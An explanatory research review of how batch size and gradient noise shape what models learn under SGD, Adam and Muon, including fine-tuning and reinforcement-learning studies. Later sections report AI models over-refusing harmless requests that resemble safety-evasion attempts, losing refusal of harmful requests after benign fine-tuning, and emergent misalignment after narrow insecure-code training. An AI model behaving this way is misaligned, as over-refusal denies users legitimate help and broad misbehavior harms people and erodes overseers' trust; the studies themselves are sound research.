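Most theory about gradient noise assumes plain SGD, but developers train language models with Adam and, increasingly, Muon. Under SGD, the average update at given weights is the same for every batch size, so noise can change the direction of training only through smaller effects, such as the penalty that Smith and Dherin's group derived. Adam and Muon transform the gradient before using it, which makes the average update depend on the noise. Changing the batch size can therefore change the direction of training even when the steps are tiny.

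### How noise changes the average update

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second. Let G_j be the exact gradient for weight j and Σ_jj the variance of that gradient across single examples. The squared batch gradient is then G_j² + Σ_jj/B on average, so a typical update is about

$$\eta\,\frac{G_j}{\sqrt{G_j^2 + \Sigma_{jj}/B}}.$$

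With a very large batch, the noise term vanishes and every weight moves by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. With a small batch, the noise dominates the denominator, and weights with equally noisy gradients move in proportion to G_j, as they would under SGD. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 10 across examples:

| Batch size | Update to first weight | Update to second weight | Ratio |
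|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 η | 0.010 η | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 η | 0.707 η | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 η | 0.995 η | 1.0 |

Raising the learning rate multiplies both updates by the same factor, so it cannot restore the ratio of 10. The linear scaling rule for SGD has no exact counterpart here.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values of that average to 1, so a pattern with strength 4 and one with strength 1 receive equally large updates.

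*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise partly undoes this equalization. Consider an optimizer that uses only the sign of a single gradient. Without noise, the sign is always right, and a weak gradient moves the weight as far as a strong one. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign is nearly random, but it is right more often when the gradient is stronger, so the average update is again roughly proportional to the gradient. The sign averages 0.38 when the gradient is half the standard deviation of the noise, and 0.08 when it is a tenth.

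### Strong and weak features under Muon

Jacobs and Burkholz work out the consequences for a linear network with two layers. Each feature of the data has a target strength λ, and the network's current strength for that feature is θ. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and weights that start aligned with the features and balanced between the layers. Each feature then grows independently of the others. Up to a rescaling of time, its growth follows one of three equations:

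$$\text{gradient flow:}\quad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(\lambda-\theta)$$

$$\text{full-batch Muon:}\quad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta)$$

$$\text{Muon with strong noise:}\quad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,(\lambda-\theta)$$

Take a strong feature with λ = 4 and a weak one with λ = 1, both starting at θ = 0.01. Under gradient flow, each grows almost exponentially at a rate set by its own λ, so the strong feature is well ahead before the weak one has really started. Under full-batch Muon, λ affects only where growth stops. Both features follow the curve √θ = 0.1 + t/2 until the weak one reaches its target at t = 1.8 and the strong one at t = 3.8. Strong noise brings back the factor λ − θ, and with it the head start of the strong feature. Because each row below has its own unit of time, times are comparable only within a row:

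| Training | Strong feature halfway | Weak feature halfway | Weak feature's progress when the strong one is halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.50 | 4.60 | 4% |
| Full-batch Muon | 2.63 | 1.21 | 100% |
| Muon with strong noise | 0.83 | 1.56 | 23% |

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple solutions first. In this model, a network that learns its features in order of strength passes through solutions that use only one or two of them. Gradient flow has this bias. Full-batch Muon lacks it, but noise restores some of it.

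The restored ordering is weak, as the last row shows, and Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their simulation of the two-layer equation does not separate the features cleanly. More layers help, because with L layers the factor √θ becomes θ raised to the power 1 − 1/L, so the equation approaches the one for two-layer gradient flow as the network gets deeper. When they trained an actual two-layer network with one example per batch, the features appeared in a much clearer sequence than the equation predicts. They suggest that real batch noise has a structure that their model leaves out by assuming equal noise in every direction.

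Noise also changed the final solution in one of their tests. The task was the same kind that Sander's group used, with 100 coefficients, 40 examples and a true rule that used only five inputs. But they stored each coefficient as a product of 20 numbers and updated those numbers by the sign of the gradient. Training with the full batch reached a low loss but spread the coefficients over many irrelevant inputs. Training with one example per batch recovered the five correct inputs. Full-batch training with added Gaussian noise also recovered them, so the benefit did not require sampled examples. When they used ordinary gradient descent and stored each coefficient as a product of two numbers, training recovered the rule with either batch size. Noise did help plain SGD in the experiment by Sander's group, so the lack of a difference here may depend on the very small starting weights.

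### Effective rank in trained networks

To look for the same effect in larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured the effective rank of the weight matrices. This is a count of how many patterns a matrix really uses. With singular values s_i, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2. If the values are 4 and 1, the effective rank is 1.65, because the larger value accounts for most of the total. If small batches make Muon favor strong features, training with them should produce matrices with a lower effective rank.

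The two researchers trained a vision transformer, DeiT-small, on ImageNet with batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Effective rank rose with batch size at all three learning rates they tried. In the product of the query and key matrices, which determines which parts of an image the network compares, it rose by about 42 percent from the smallest batch to the largest. Accuracy tended to fall as the batch grew. The two largest batch sizes had only one run each, but smaller datasets with three seeds per setting showed the same trend.

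The effect was far smaller in a language model. The pair trained a Llama model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens of web text, with three seeds for each setting:

| Sequences per batch | Total effective rank, fixed η | Accuracy, fixed η | Total effective rank, scaled η | Accuracy, scaled η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 42,928 | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 40.48% | 42,952 | 40.71% |
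| 1,024 | 43,182 | 40.18% | 43,048 | 40.78% |

Quadrupling the batch raised the total by 0.6 percent at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3 percent when η rose in proportion to B. Both increases are much larger than the variation between seeds, so the effect is real but tiny. The vision and language percentages are not directly comparable, because the vision result covers a 24-fold range of batch sizes and a single product of matrices, while the language result covers a fourfold range and every linear layer.

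Fewer updates may explain part of the rise in effective rank. All the Llama runs processed the same number of tokens, so training with the largest batch took a quarter as many updates as training with the smallest. Scaling the learning rate η compensates for having fewer updates, and it roughly halved the increase. The remaining difference is between models of nearly equal accuracy, which makes it the more interesting comparison. But effective rank describes the weights, not the outputs, and a difference of 0.3 percent gives little reason to expect the two models to behave differently.

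### Adam on one example at a time

*Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) gives the strongest proof that batch size can change the solution under Adam. It studies linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. When a classifier can get every training example right, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so solutions are compared by the direction the weights converge to. Optimizers tend to favor a large margin, meaning a high score for the correct label on the hardest training example, but they differ in what they hold fixed while enlarging it. The ℓ2 solution has the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights, while the ℓ∞ solution has the largest margin when no single weight may exceed a given size.

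Suppose every training example has a strong cue with value 2 and a weak cue with value 1. The ℓ2 solution weights the cues in the ratio 2 to 1, while the ℓ∞ solution weights them equally. On a new input, the strong cue has the wrong sign, with a value of −0.8, and the weak cue is still 1. The ℓ2 score is 2 × (−0.8) + 1 = −0.6 and the ℓ∞ score is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so only the ℓ∞ classifier is right. If the weak cue has the wrong sign instead, with values of 0.8 and −1, the scores are 0.6 and −0.2, and only the ℓ2 classifier is right.

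Earlier work had shown that full-batch Adam converges to the ℓ∞ solution, and that SGD converges to the ℓ2 solution at any batch size. Baek and colleagues proved that Adam with one example per batch instead converges to the ℓ2 solution on data where all the features within an example have the same magnitude. In full-batch Adam, the denominator of the update comes from the square of the average gradient, so dividing by it cancels the gradient's size and leaves only the sign. In per-example Adam, the denominator comes from the average of the squared single-example gradients. On this data that average is the same for every weight, so dividing by it does not favor any feature.

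Per-example Adam behaved differently on other data. With ten random examples of 50 features each, it converged to a direction that matched neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ solution, but was closer to the ℓ2 solution than full-batch Adam's direction was. On a dataset where each example had one dominant feature, it reached the ℓ∞ solution. So the effect of batch size depends on the data as well as the optimizer.

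The proofs cover linear models trained indefinitely at the two extreme batch sizes. For general data, they also assume that Adam averages squared gradients over a very long stretch of training. Baek and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why Adam's advantage over SGD is largest with large batches.

They also prove that a related optimizer, Signum, remains biased toward the ℓ∞ solution at any batch size. Signum uses the sign of a running average of gradients, and a long enough average cancels most of the noise before Signum takes the sign.

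Muon also averages gradients before it equalizes them, so momentum should weaken the effect that Jacobs and Burkholz describe. With a momentum setting of 0.95 and a slowly changing gradient, the running average has one thirty-ninth of the variance of a single batch's gradient, so the update is as noisy as it would be with a batch 39 times as large and no momentum. Jacobs and Burkholz leave momentum out of their equations, but the features still appeared in sequence when they added it to their small linear network.

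### Adam's memory and flat regions

Batch size also affects which settings of Adam lead to flat regions of the loss. Adam has two memory settings, β₁ for the average of gradients and β₂ for the average of squared gradients. The closer a setting is to 1, the further back its average reaches. The common defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, but developers of large language models often lower β₂ to 0.95.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, use the same kind of calculation as Smith and Dherin's group. Adam's averages contain gradients from earlier positions of the weights, and on average this has the effect of an extra term in the update. Without noise, the term penalizes the sum of the absolute gradients, a rough measure of sharpness, with strength

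$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}.$$

At the default settings, this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means that full-batch Adam is biased toward steeper regions. With β₂ = 0.95, the value is only −10, and with β₁ = β₂ it is zero.

Noise adds a positive term proportional to the simple noise scale divided by the batch size, and this term grows with β₂. For β₁ = 0.9, the two effects balance when the batch is about twice the simple noise scale. A higher β₂ favors flatter regions when the batch is well below that size and sharper regions when it is well above. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend keeping β₁ well below β₂ for small batches and setting them equal for large ones.

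They tested this on a small transformer trained for many passes over WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With small batches, a higher β₂ mostly improved the best validation result, and the trend gradually reversed as the batch grew. They then trained a Llama model with 280 million weights on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any batch. The trend in sharpness again reversed between a small and a large batch. The theory uses one average noise level instead of a separate level for each weight and ignores higher powers of the noise, so they claim to predict only the direction of the effect.

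This complicates any comparison of batch sizes under Adam that retunes only the learning rate, because with β₁ and β₂ fixed at their defaults, the large-batch run is also pulled more strongly toward sharp regions. Keskar's group trained all their networks with Adam, so if they used the default settings, this pull may have contributed to the sharp minima they found. The consequences for behavior on unfamiliar inputs are less clear, because flatness predicted such behavior poorly in the tests by Andriushchenko's group.

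### Simple features as help and as shortcuts

If small batches make Adam and Muon favor strong, simple features, the effect on shortcuts depends on whether the simple feature is the shortcut. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied cases where it was. They trained small networks with SGD and Adam to tell pictures of the digit 0, marked with a red patch, from pictures of 1 and 2, marked with a green patch. When they swapped the colors in the test pictures, the network trained with SGD got 66.6 percent right and the one trained with Adam got 86 percent.

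The difference also appeared on a two-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR data, in which the shortcut digit agreed with the label in 95 percent of training images. On the worst group of test images, accuracy was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0 and 84.7 percent. The SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about the objects, but its original last layer hardly used that information.

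Vasudeva and colleagues explain this with a classification problem in which one input separates the classes fairly well and a second improves the boundary. They prove that gradient descent uses only the first input, while Adam without momentum uses both. Their proof uses exact gradients, which make Adam's updates depend most closely on the sign of the gradient. With small batches, Adam behaves more like SGD and might lose some of this advantage, but this is an inference because they compared optimizers, not batch sizes. They also note that a preference for simple features can improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

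The result reverses when the shortcut is the weaker feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD mainly learned the digit's shape and was more accurate on digits without the pixel. The network trained with Muon learned both cues together and relied more on the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon, because SGD's bias toward the stronger feature now favored the shortcut.

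They also tested whether networks find a rule that several tasks share. They trained a small transformer to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, moving forward by 1, 2 or 3 places or backward by 1 or 3. The network trained with SGD could step backward by 2, which it had never seen, almost as well as it stepped forward by 2, but the one trained with Muon could not. In a second task, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats after seeing 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD generalized to the rest, while the one trained with a simplified Muon without momentum fitted only the combinations it had seen.

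Learning simple features first can therefore help a network discover a general rule, which matters as much for behavior in unfamiliar situations as resisting shortcuts does. Noise may not always restore SGD's behavior, however. In the translation experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained on random batches, and the noise was not enough to make the simplified Muon behave like SGD.

Other evidence favors learning many features at once. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers and two language models, tuning the learning rate for each optimizer. They tested the classifiers on images with noise, blur and similar damage, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon gave the best average result for each of the four networks. Its features also worked at least as well as those from Adam and SGD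 when the classifiers were reused for new tasks such as recognizing flowers or cars.

Ruan and colleagues measured the effective rank of the networks' internal activity, using squared singular values. In a vision transformer it averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. Muon had both the highest effective rank and the best accuracy on damaged images, but Adam did better than SGD on those images despite its lower rank. Jacobs and Burkholz measured the effective rank of weights instead, and in their ImageNet runs higher effective rank went with larger batches and lower accuracy. So effective rank alone can't show whether a network will cope well with unfamiliar inputs. Blurred images and typing errors also don't test whether a network relies on shortcuts, because the usual cues are still present and only harder to read.

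A weaker simplicity bias may also improve ordinary accuracy. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs*, weakened the bias by changing the training data. They used a small model to find the examples that networks learn late, then repeated or varied those examples when fine-tuning language models on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with both AdamW and Muon, by up to 18 percent in relative terms. This gain is not clear evidence about simplicity bias, because the extra examples may have helped by giving the models more training on hard problems.

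The theory thus predicts that whether smaller batches improve robustness depends on the optimizer, the data and which feature is stronger. In the planted-shortcut experiments with SGD, smaller batches mostly reduced reliance on the shortcut. Under Muon, and on some data under Adam, smaller batches should strengthen the preference for whichever feature is stronger. That would work against the benefit seen with SGD when the shortcut is stronger, as planted shortcuts usually are, and add to it when the core feature is stronger.

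Researchers rarely know which feature is stronger in a language model. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests could rely on alarming words or on what the answer would let someone do. If alarming words are the stronger cue in the training data, small-batch noise under Muon would favor them, and the model might refuse a harmless question about poisons while answering a dangerous request worded mildly. With a larger batch, it would learn both cues at similar rates. This example is an extrapolation from linear networks and small classifiers, and the measured effect of batch size on the Llama model's weights was well under 1 percent.

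## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at different batch sizes

Developers shape most of a language model's behavior after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both methods can directly target when a model refuses or how confident it sounds, so batch size at this stage could change such dispositions without first affecting general ability.

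The datasets are also small. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned models on three tasks with 1,501 to 4,046 training examples and went through each dataset twice. With the smallest dataset, a batch size of 16 gives about 188 updates and a batch size of 64 gives about 47. The pretraining of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took about 447,000. Because the examples repeat, gradient noise could act as a regularizer, as it seems to in Min's repeated-data pretraining. But with so few updates, a larger batch may also end training before the model has changed much.

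### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but later training can unintentionally undo this. In a 2023 study, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken refusal (described in Stanford HAI, 2024).

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argued that poor training settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. With standard settings, 15.96 percent of its answers were unsafe. They then tried other batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths. The best combination reduced unsafe answers to 4.62 percent and raised the model's score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

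That comparison changed several settings at once, so it does not isolate batch size. A test of gradient accumulation, which averages the gradients of several batches before each update, comes closer. For a language model, this is equivalent to using a larger batch. Models trained with more accumulation gave fewer unsafe answers and were about as useful. Kim and colleagues believe that small batches and high learning rates easily push a model out of a "safety basin", a region of weights where it still refuses harmful requests.

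More accumulation also means fewer updates per epoch. The group trained for more epochs where a setting slowed learning, so undertraining is a less likely explanation. With longer training, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.56 to 8.56 percent at a lower learning rate but stayed high at a high learning rate.

Kim's group tested the idea of a basin by adding random noise to the weights of the original chat model. At a standard deviation of 0.004, its refusals disappeared while its usefulness declined only slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further gave more unsafe answers. Both results concern robustness to changes in weights, not inputs. Fine-tuning follows a gradient instead of moving the weights at random, so the noise test doesn't show how far a particular run can safely move them.

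The tuned settings also reduced unsafe answers in two other models, but all three models did worse on harmless requests written to resemble attempts to evade safety training:

| Model | Unsafe answers, standard settings | Unsafe answers, tuned settings | Score on harmless requests, standard settings | Score on harmless requests, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 15.96% | 4.62% | 80.48 | 74.76 |
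| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 63.46% | 13.27% | 88.57 | 80.00 |
| Phi-3, 3 billion weights | 49.04% | 18.27% | 82.86 | 77.62 |

Some of the safety improvement may therefore come from greater caution with any suspicious-looking request, rather than a better ability to recognize harm. But the drop in unsafe answers is much larger than the drop on harmless requests, so general caution probably does not explain all of the improvement.

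The choice of training data had at least as large an effect as the settings. Kim's group found no unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a similar result within one dataset. It divides Dolly into five parts by predicted risk and fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on each. The riskier parts did more damage at every learning rate, but lower rates reduced the damage. At 0.00001, the riskiest part led to 13.9 percent unsafe answers, far fewer than at higher rates.

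The exact percentages depend on how researchers count safe answers. Kim's main measure treats an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot", "illegal" and even "Hello!", so an answer that said "Hello!" and then gave dangerous instructions would count as safe. The group also had GPT-4o rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average for Llama-2 fell from 1.594 to 1.338, which supports the direction of the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings, and that different AI judges can disagree about the same text. It cites one team that found slightly less harmful behavior after five epochs than after one, and another that found more harm as training went on.

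### Learning without forgetting

Losing the habit of refusal is one form of forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while learning a new task. Joshi and colleagues studied forgetting more broadly by comparing settings under which a model learned a new task about equally well and measuring its loss of other abilities. Each row below compares a gentle setting, with a low learning rate and a small batch, to an aggressive one. Results are percentage-point changes from the original model, averaged over three seeds.

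| Model and new task | Gentle: learning rate, batch | New task | Earlier abilities | Aggressive: learning rate, batch | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | 0.00001, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 | 0.00005, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00001, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 | 0.00005, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.000005, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 | 0.00005, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
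| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 0.00002, 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 | 0.0001, 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | 0.00002, 16 | +24.6 | −3.9 | 0.0001, 128 | +26.3 | −20.8 |

A developer who looked only at the new task would choose the aggressive setting in three of the five cases. These include the first case, where that setting scored one point higher on the new task but lost nine more points of earlier ability.

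The large batches may not have caused the forgetting, because the learning rate rose with the batch size. The ratio η/B, which governs noise under plain SGD, does not explain the difference either. In the first row, the two settings have nearly the same ratio. In both general-knowledge rows and the last row, the aggressive setting caused far more forgetting despite having a lower ratio.

Joshi's group used AdamW, for which scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size tends to work better. Under that rule, going from 16 to 128 examples would justify multiplying the learning rate by about 2.8, but the aggressive settings multiplied it by 5. In the first row, the rule gives a factor of 2, and the actual factor was again 5. By this rule, the learning rate in all five aggressive runs was 1.8 to 5 times too high for the batch, which could explain the forgetting without any separate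 effect of batch size.

The group also varied batch size at fixed learning rates. At rates too low to cause severe forgetting, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned the new task about as well as or better than those trained with 32 or 64, and forgot no more. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models with the smaller batch size learned more because they received more updates in the same two epochs. At higher rates, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and training methods.

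These results seem to contradict Kim's finding that larger effective batches protected refusal. Both could be right if batch size matters only at high learning rates, where averaging over more examples prevents some large updates in poor directions. At low rates, the updates may already be small enough to be safe. Joshi's group also argue that larger batches stabilize aggressive training, but their results at high learning rates are too mixed to confirm it.

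When the group chose settings to balance gain and forgetting, they picked the smallest batch for all three tasks, both for Qwen2.5-7B and for a version with 14 billion weights. Refusal still weakened in the 7-billion-weight model, even at these settings:

| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting attempts to evade safety training | Mathematics | Multiple-choice knowledge |
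|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.2 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry questions | 75.1 | 18.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Using software tools | 73.8 | 17.6 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Bar exam questions | 65.2 | 10.7 | 52.9 | 71.6 |

After training on bar exam questions, the model scored 12 points lower on refusal and 19 points lower on mathematics, but its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed. Across the experiments, most of the loss was on tests where the model had to write its own answer. The model may have carried over a style of answering from the new task that interferes with both refusing and writing out mathematical solutions, so a lower refusal score does not necessarily mean that it has become more willing to help with harm. Joshi's group suggest testing the same abilities in several formats to distinguish lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

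Two of their other findings weaken the simpler explanations. Severe forgetting began early in training, so shortening the run would not have prevented it. They also saw no clear difference in how far the weights moved between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. Kim's group, by contrast, found that greater distance was associated with unsafe answers. The direction of movement may matter as much as the distance, and refusal may also be more sensitive to distance than average performance across many abilities is.

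### What a batch is in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes G answers to each of B prompts, so the batch size is B × G. The update averages over all of these answers. A batch of 256 answers could contain 256 prompts with one answer each or 32 prompts with eight answers each.

These two batches do not have the same noise. Suppose that the gradient varies between prompts with variance τ² and between answers to the same prompt with variance ω². If the answers are independent, the variance of the batch's average gradient is

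$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{G}\right).$$

More prompts reduce both parts of the noise, but more answers per prompt reduce only the second. This is a simplification, because many current methods also score each answer against the others for the same prompt. GRPO, for example, credits each answer for how far its reward exceeds the prompt's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, this happens in 43 percent of groups of eight answers but only about 3 percent of groups of 32.

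Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning because the model produces its own training data. If an update makes a certain kind of answer more likely, that kind of answer will tend to appear more often in later batches, where it can earn further reward. A small random difference early on could therefore grow instead of averaging out. This makes it more plausible that batch size changes what a model learns in reinforcement learning than in single-pass pretraining, but whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

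Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems. They raised the batch from 32 to 128 prompts with eight answers each:

| Model and problem set | Training accuracy, 32 prompts | Training accuracy, 128 prompts | Test accuracy, 32 prompts | Test accuracy, 128 prompts |
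|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 78% | 87% | 56% | 61% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87% | 95% | 64% | 62% |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 87% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen, MATH | 43% | 52% | 34% | 36% |
| Llama, MATH | 63% | 76% | 33% | 36% |
| OLMo, MATH | 30% | 35% | 21% | 22% |

Test accuracy changed by between −2 and +5 points, while training accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points, and the gap between them widened in all six cases. This resembles the overfitting that large batches caused in repeated-data pretraining, but extra repetition could have widened the gap even if lower noise had no effect. The group measured progress by the number of updates, and a batch of 128 prompts goes through the problems four times as fast.

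When the batch was increased further, from 256 to 2,048, using a modified method that reuses earlier answers, test accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points and training accuracy by 8 to 15. Large batches thus had little effect on test accuracy in these experiments.

In some cases, how the group divided a batch between prompts and answers mattered more than the batch's size. With 256 answers per update, 32 prompts with eight answers each gave test accuracy 1 to 16 points higher than 256 prompts with one answer each, for every model and problem set. The formula for the noise predicts the opposite, because spreading the answers over more prompts should make the average gradient more precise. Using one answer per prompt probably did worse because there were no other answers to compare it with. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues updated the model on only one answer per prompt but used seven others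 for comparison, which raised test accuracy by up to 10 points.

All these tests used problems similar to the training data, so they could not detect a change in conduct elsewhere.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, did test models on unfamiliar tasks, and they trained something close to a disposition. They wanted a model to express high confidence only when it was likely to be right, so that a person could check the doubtful answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and the model had to state its confidence after each answer.

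They measured success with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. To calculate it, they sorted a model's answers from most to least confident, found the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaged these rates. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average is about 0.06. If the wrong answer is the most confident, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.52. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its AURC differs because the measure depends on confidence as well as accuracy.

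Luo's group ranked all the answers in a batch by confidence, then rewarded the right ones and penalized the wrong ones, with larger rewards and penalties for more confident answers. On HotPotQA, the resulting model's confidence averaged 0.89 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. (These averages cover only questions that all the trained models in the comparison got right or all got wrong, so differences in accuracy do not affect them.) The model had therefore learned to express doubt from the reward, which shows that this stage of training can directly change a model's behavior.

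The group then varied the number of prompts per batch and answers per prompt. The third column shows the approximate number of updates in one pass over the 20,000 training questions, and the remaining columns show AURC.

| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Updates | HotPotQA questions | Unfamiliar mathematics | Other unfamiliar questions | All unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
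| 48 | 32 | 417 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 32 | 625 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 32 | 1,250 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 48 | 16 | 417 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 16 | 625 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Cutting the batch from 48 prompts to 16 barely changed AURC (lower is better) on HotPotQA questions, the kind used in training, raising it from 0.44 to 0.45. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller batch raised AURC from 0.41 to 0.48, while halving the number of answers per prompt instead raised it only to 0.42. Testing only on HotPotQA would have missed the damage from the smaller batch.

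Almost all of that damage was in mathematics. The model's AURC on the two mathematics tests averaged about 0.38 before training. Training with 48 prompts improved it to 0.30, but training with 32 or 16 prompts and the same number of answers made it worse than before training. Batch size made almost no difference on the other unfamiliar questions, which covered science, general facts and common sense. This pattern fits the loss of a particular skill, or of good judgment about that skill, better than a general change in how honestly the model reports its doubts.

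Luo and colleagues suspect that the cause is forgetting. Smaller batches mean more updates in one pass over the data, and they trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. But the number of updates can't fully explain the result, because the two runs with 32 prompts made the same number of updates, yet AURC on mathematics was 0.49 with 32 answers per prompt and 0.39 with 16. Doubling the updates from 625 to 1,250 made almost no further difference.

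A smaller batch also changes the reward, which depends on an answer's rank within the batch, but this does not explain the results well either. The most confident answer gains or loses about 7.9 points in a batch of 1,536 answers and 6.8 points in a batch of 512. Two runs both ranked 512 answers at a time, yet AURC on mathematics was 0.50 with 16 prompts and 32 answers per prompt, and 0.39 with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt.

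Chance differences between training runs might explain some of this irregular pattern. Luo's group repeated their main comparison with five seeds and got standard deviations of about 0.01, but they sampled new answers at test time, apparently from the same trained models, so this does not measure how much AURC would vary between training runs. Repeating the runs with 32 and 16 prompts from several seeds, with a learning rate tuned for each batch size, would show whether the loss in mathematics is real and whether it comes from the extra updates.

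This result also conflicts with the idea that smaller batches generalize better. In Joshi's supervised fine-tuning, models trained with small batches went through more updates but did not forget more, as long as the learning rate was low enough. The learning rate Luo's group used may have been too high for the smaller batches. It was 0.00001, the same as in some of Joshi's gentle settings, but Luo's group trained only a small set of added weights and used a different training signal, so the rates are not directly comparable.

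### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, such as general misbehavior after training on insecure code, is the clearest known case of narrow fine-tuning broadly changing a model's behavior. The model can fit the training data in at least two ways, by behaving badly only on the trained task or by behaving badly in general. Implicit regularization could determine which of these it learns.

Research presented at ICLR 2026 found that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, meaning that small disturbances to the weights do less damage to its fit to the training data. It is also more efficient, meaning that a smaller change to the weights achieves a good fit. Ordinary training therefore tends to find the broad solution, even though the narrow one would also fit the data. Research presented at ICML 2026 tested 29 learning-rate schedules. Neither experiment varied the batch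 size.

If the broad solution is also the flatter one, gradient noise might help training find it, because noise tends to push training out of sharp regions. Small batches would then encourage broad misbehavior, and flatness would be harmful instead of helpful. A large batch might not prevent that misbehavior, since the broad solution would still need a smaller change to the weights. This is only a hypothesis, because it combines a result about stability with a theory of noise whose link to generalization is disputed.

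Differences in the number of updates could easily hide such an effect, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that the broad misbehavior develops late, and a run with a larger batch may end before then. A fair test would match models on the narrow task and on the number of updates. It would also check that they have kept their other abilities, because the severe forgetting in Joshi's experiments began early and a damaged model can give bad answers for reasons unrelated to its values.

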